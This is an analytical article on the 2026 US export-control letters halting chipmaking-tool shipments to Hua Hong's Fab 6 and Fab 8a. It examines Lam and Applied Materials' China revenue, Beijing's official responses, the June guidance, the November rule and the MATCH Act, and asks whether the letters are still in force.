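The toolmakers report their sales in China. The dollar figures below for Lam's March and June quarters are approximate because they are China's share of revenue multiplied by the total revenue in Lam Research (2026).

| Company | Quarter ending in | Revenue from China | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | March 2026 | $1.99 billion | 34% |
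| Lam Research | June 2026 | $1.75 billion | 26% |
| Lam Research | September 2026 | $2.89 billion | 35% |
| Applied Materials | April 2026 | $2.09 billion | 27% |
| Applied Materials | July 2026 | $2.51 billion | 28% |

China's share of Lam's sales fell by eight percentage points in the June quarter, when BIS sent the letters, but the letters may not have caused the drop. Applied Materials sold 20 percent more in China in the three months after April 26 than in the three months before. If both companies had to stop supplying the same two factories, something else must explain most of the difference between their results. Lam's sales in China then rose by about 65 percent in the September quarter. Other Chinese customers could have placed those orders, so the increase doesn't mean that BIS had withdrawn the letters.

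China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell from 35 percent in the July quarter of 2025 to 28 percent a year later, mostly because the company's sales elsewhere grew quickly. That growth came mainly from demand for AI chips. Sales in China fell by only 2 percent.

If Lam had been due to sell $150 million of machines to Fab 6 and Fab 8a in the June quarter, and the letters stopped every sale, they would have lowered China's share from about 27.6 percent to 26 percent. An outsider could not distinguish a change that small from the ordinary variation in factory construction.

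The totals also combine multinational and domestic customers, because both companies count sales by where the customer's factory is. A South Korean company's plant in China, for example, counts as China. Bettinger said that Lam's sales to multinational companies in China grew in the June quarter while sales to domestic customers fell, so domestic sales must have fallen by more than the overall decline of roughly $240 million. That is a little closer to what one would expect from the letters, but Lam has many domestic customers, so the decline may not have come from Hua Hong.

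Bettinger also said that customers in China had spent less on mature nodes, the older generations of chip technology. The letters could have contributed to this decline even though they were about advanced chips, because Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28- and 22-nanometer plant, and Lam may count sales to it as mature-node business.

A lost order also doesn't necessarily reduce a toolmaker's sales. Hill said in May that Applied Materials' top priority was to increase output to meet demand. A company that can sell every machine it builds may be able to send one intended for Fab 6 to a chipmaker in Taiwan. It might have to modify the machine first, since Applied Materials configures its products for each customer. Nvidia had a much harder problem with the H20, which it had designed mainly for China.

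I-Connect007 reports KLA revenue of $3.66 billion for the June quarter and $4.14 billion for the September quarter, but it doesn't separate out China, so the figures add little evidence about what the letters changed.

One of Reuters's sources warned in April that American suppliers could lose billions of dollars. The warning may still prove right if the source meant orders from Hua Hong, but there is little sign so far of lower total sales, since all three companies grew after April.

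### Hua Hong's schedule and replacement tools

Huali's deadline for its first 7-nanometer capacity is the end of 2026, according to Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong*. As of early December, the toolmakers' sales and the government statements since April do not show whether Huali will meet it.

The letters' effect on the schedule depends heavily on which tools had arrived by late April. If Fab 6 already had most of the American tools for its first 7-nanometer line, the letters would mainly hinder expansion, as well as maintenance if they covered spare parts. If Fab 6 was still waiting for a few critical tools, the letters could delay the whole line. Fab 8a was probably more vulnerable, because Reuters's sources believed it was still under construction.

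Hua Hong could look for substitutes from SiCarrier and other toolmakers, but substitution takes time even when a suitable machine exists, because engineers have to adjust the process to the new machine and check that the resulting chips work. Applied Materials warns investors that foreign and Chinese companies may displace it if it fails to get licenses, and Lam reports more exposure to foreign competition. Both companies have an interest in emphasizing this risk when they argue against new controls, and neither identifies a machine that Hua Hong bought instead of one of theirs.

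Even news about whether Huali met its target for the 7-nanometer line would be hard to interpret. It might have met the target using American machines that arrived before the letters, or missed it because too few chips on each wafer worked.

### Beijing's replies to the public measures

Chinese officials criticized two further American chip measures after the foreign ministry's brief answer about Hua Hong at its April briefing. On June 4, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian responded to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" by accusing Washington of repeatedly abusing export controls and urging it to "correct its wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

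The second response was sharper. On November 17, a day after the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to AI chips, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also said it ran counter to understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Neither spokesperson mentioned Hua Hong in these accounts.

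Both statements were harsher than the April answer about the letters, perhaps because these measures were public. The November rule also affected many more Chinese companies than the letters did, which alone could explain the harsher tone.

### The June guidance and the November rule

After the 2022 letters, BIS published a rule on chip factories within about ten weeks of Lam's disclosure. The two main public measures on chips after April 2026 were not about chip factories.

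The June measure was guidance on AI chips for the overseas units of Chinese companies. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as more of a clarification than a new restriction, since existing rules already prevented those units from buying advanced AI chips freely. The guidance covered who could buy finished chips, so it did not restrict the machines going to Fab 6 or Fab 8a.

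The November rule went further, requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It aimed to stop Chinese customers from using restricted chips through data centers in other countries. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the rule as a way to keep America's best AI chips from China. The rule also tightened the checks that foundries make on their customers, but those checks control chip sales and do not require a toolmaker to get a license for a machine going to a Chinese foundry.

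The list of countries could cause confusion because toolmakers have plants in some of them. Applied Materials, for example, told investors in May that it was adding a manufacturing center in Singapore. The November rule covers advanced chips going into Singapore but not an etching machine shipped from Singapore to Shanghai, so Chris McGuire's concern about toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries remains.

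The measures may even have made Hua Hong's project more valuable. If a Chinese AI company can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it has more reason to buy chips made in China. A factory that can make them at 7 nanometers would then find customers more easily.

The origin of the November rule may also explain why no rule on chip factories had followed the April letters. Sing Tao Daily's *美商務部收緊芯片出口管制* (2026) reports that, according to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its contents. McGuire told the newspaper's source that this was unprecedented and that he thought the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to act. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the previous week that Commerce had blocked action for months. Commerce did not respond to a request for comment about the disagreement.

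That dispute was about AI chips, and the same officials may not have disagreed about chipmaking tools. But if Commerce was generally reluctant to publish new restrictions, that could help explain why there were so few Entity List additions and no rule based on the Hua Hong letters. The time needed to draft a rule is a less convincing explanation after seven months.

### The bills in Congress

The MATCH Act, the bill that would name Hua Hong as a restricted entity, comes much closer to the subject of the letters.

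| Measure | What it is about | Does it cover Fab 6 and Fab 8a? | Does it cover machines from toolmakers' foreign plants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June guidance | AI chips for overseas units of Chinese companies | No | No |
| November rule | Advanced chips sent to five countries | No | No |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment for named Chinese companies | Probably, if it includes Hua Hong's subsidiaries | Depends on how the final text defines the equipment |

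If the final text named only the parent company and not its subsidiaries, suppliers might argue that it didn't cover Fab 8a, much as they can with the Entity List while BIS's Affiliates Rule is suspended.

The bill's pressure on allied governments is aimed at Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, which a letter often cannot restrict. An American company's plant in Malaysia is a separate problem, which Congress could solve by covering everything that American companies and their subsidiaries make anywhere, or by extending a foreign direct product rule to more machines.

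A law would also be harder to trade away than a letter. If Congress named Hua Hong in a statute, the administration could ease the restriction only as far as the statute allowed, for example through a waiver.

The Remote Access Security Act would not add anything here, because a chip factory needs the machine itself.

### Are the letters still in force?

It is not publicly known whether the Hua Hong letters were still in force in early December 2026. BIS could have withdrawn them, widened them to other factories, or kept them in place while approving some applications. The toolmakers' sales figures are consistent with any of these.

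The gap exists because BIS imposed the halt by letter. BIS publishes rule amendments and Entity List removals in the Federal Register, but it can issue and withdraw a letter without any public notice. It doesn't normally publish its decisions on individual license applications either. So even someone with a copy of an April letter could not tell from it whether machines were reaching Fab 6 in December.

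The public learned from the recipients' announcements that earlier letters had ended. Synopsys and Enterprise Products Partners had already told investors about their restrictions, so they had a reason to report the withdrawals. A toolmaker that never disclosed its Hua Hong letter would not have the same reason to announce that BIS had lifted it.

The customer's disclosures are less useful than they were in 2020. SMIC was a listed company when BIS restricted its suppliers, so it had to tell shareholders what it knew. Hua Hong Semiconductor is also listed, but it probably owns neither factory, and Huali's advanced business does not appear to be listed separately. Unless BIS, a recipient or another unnamed source comes forward, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a restriction is still in force or ended months ago.
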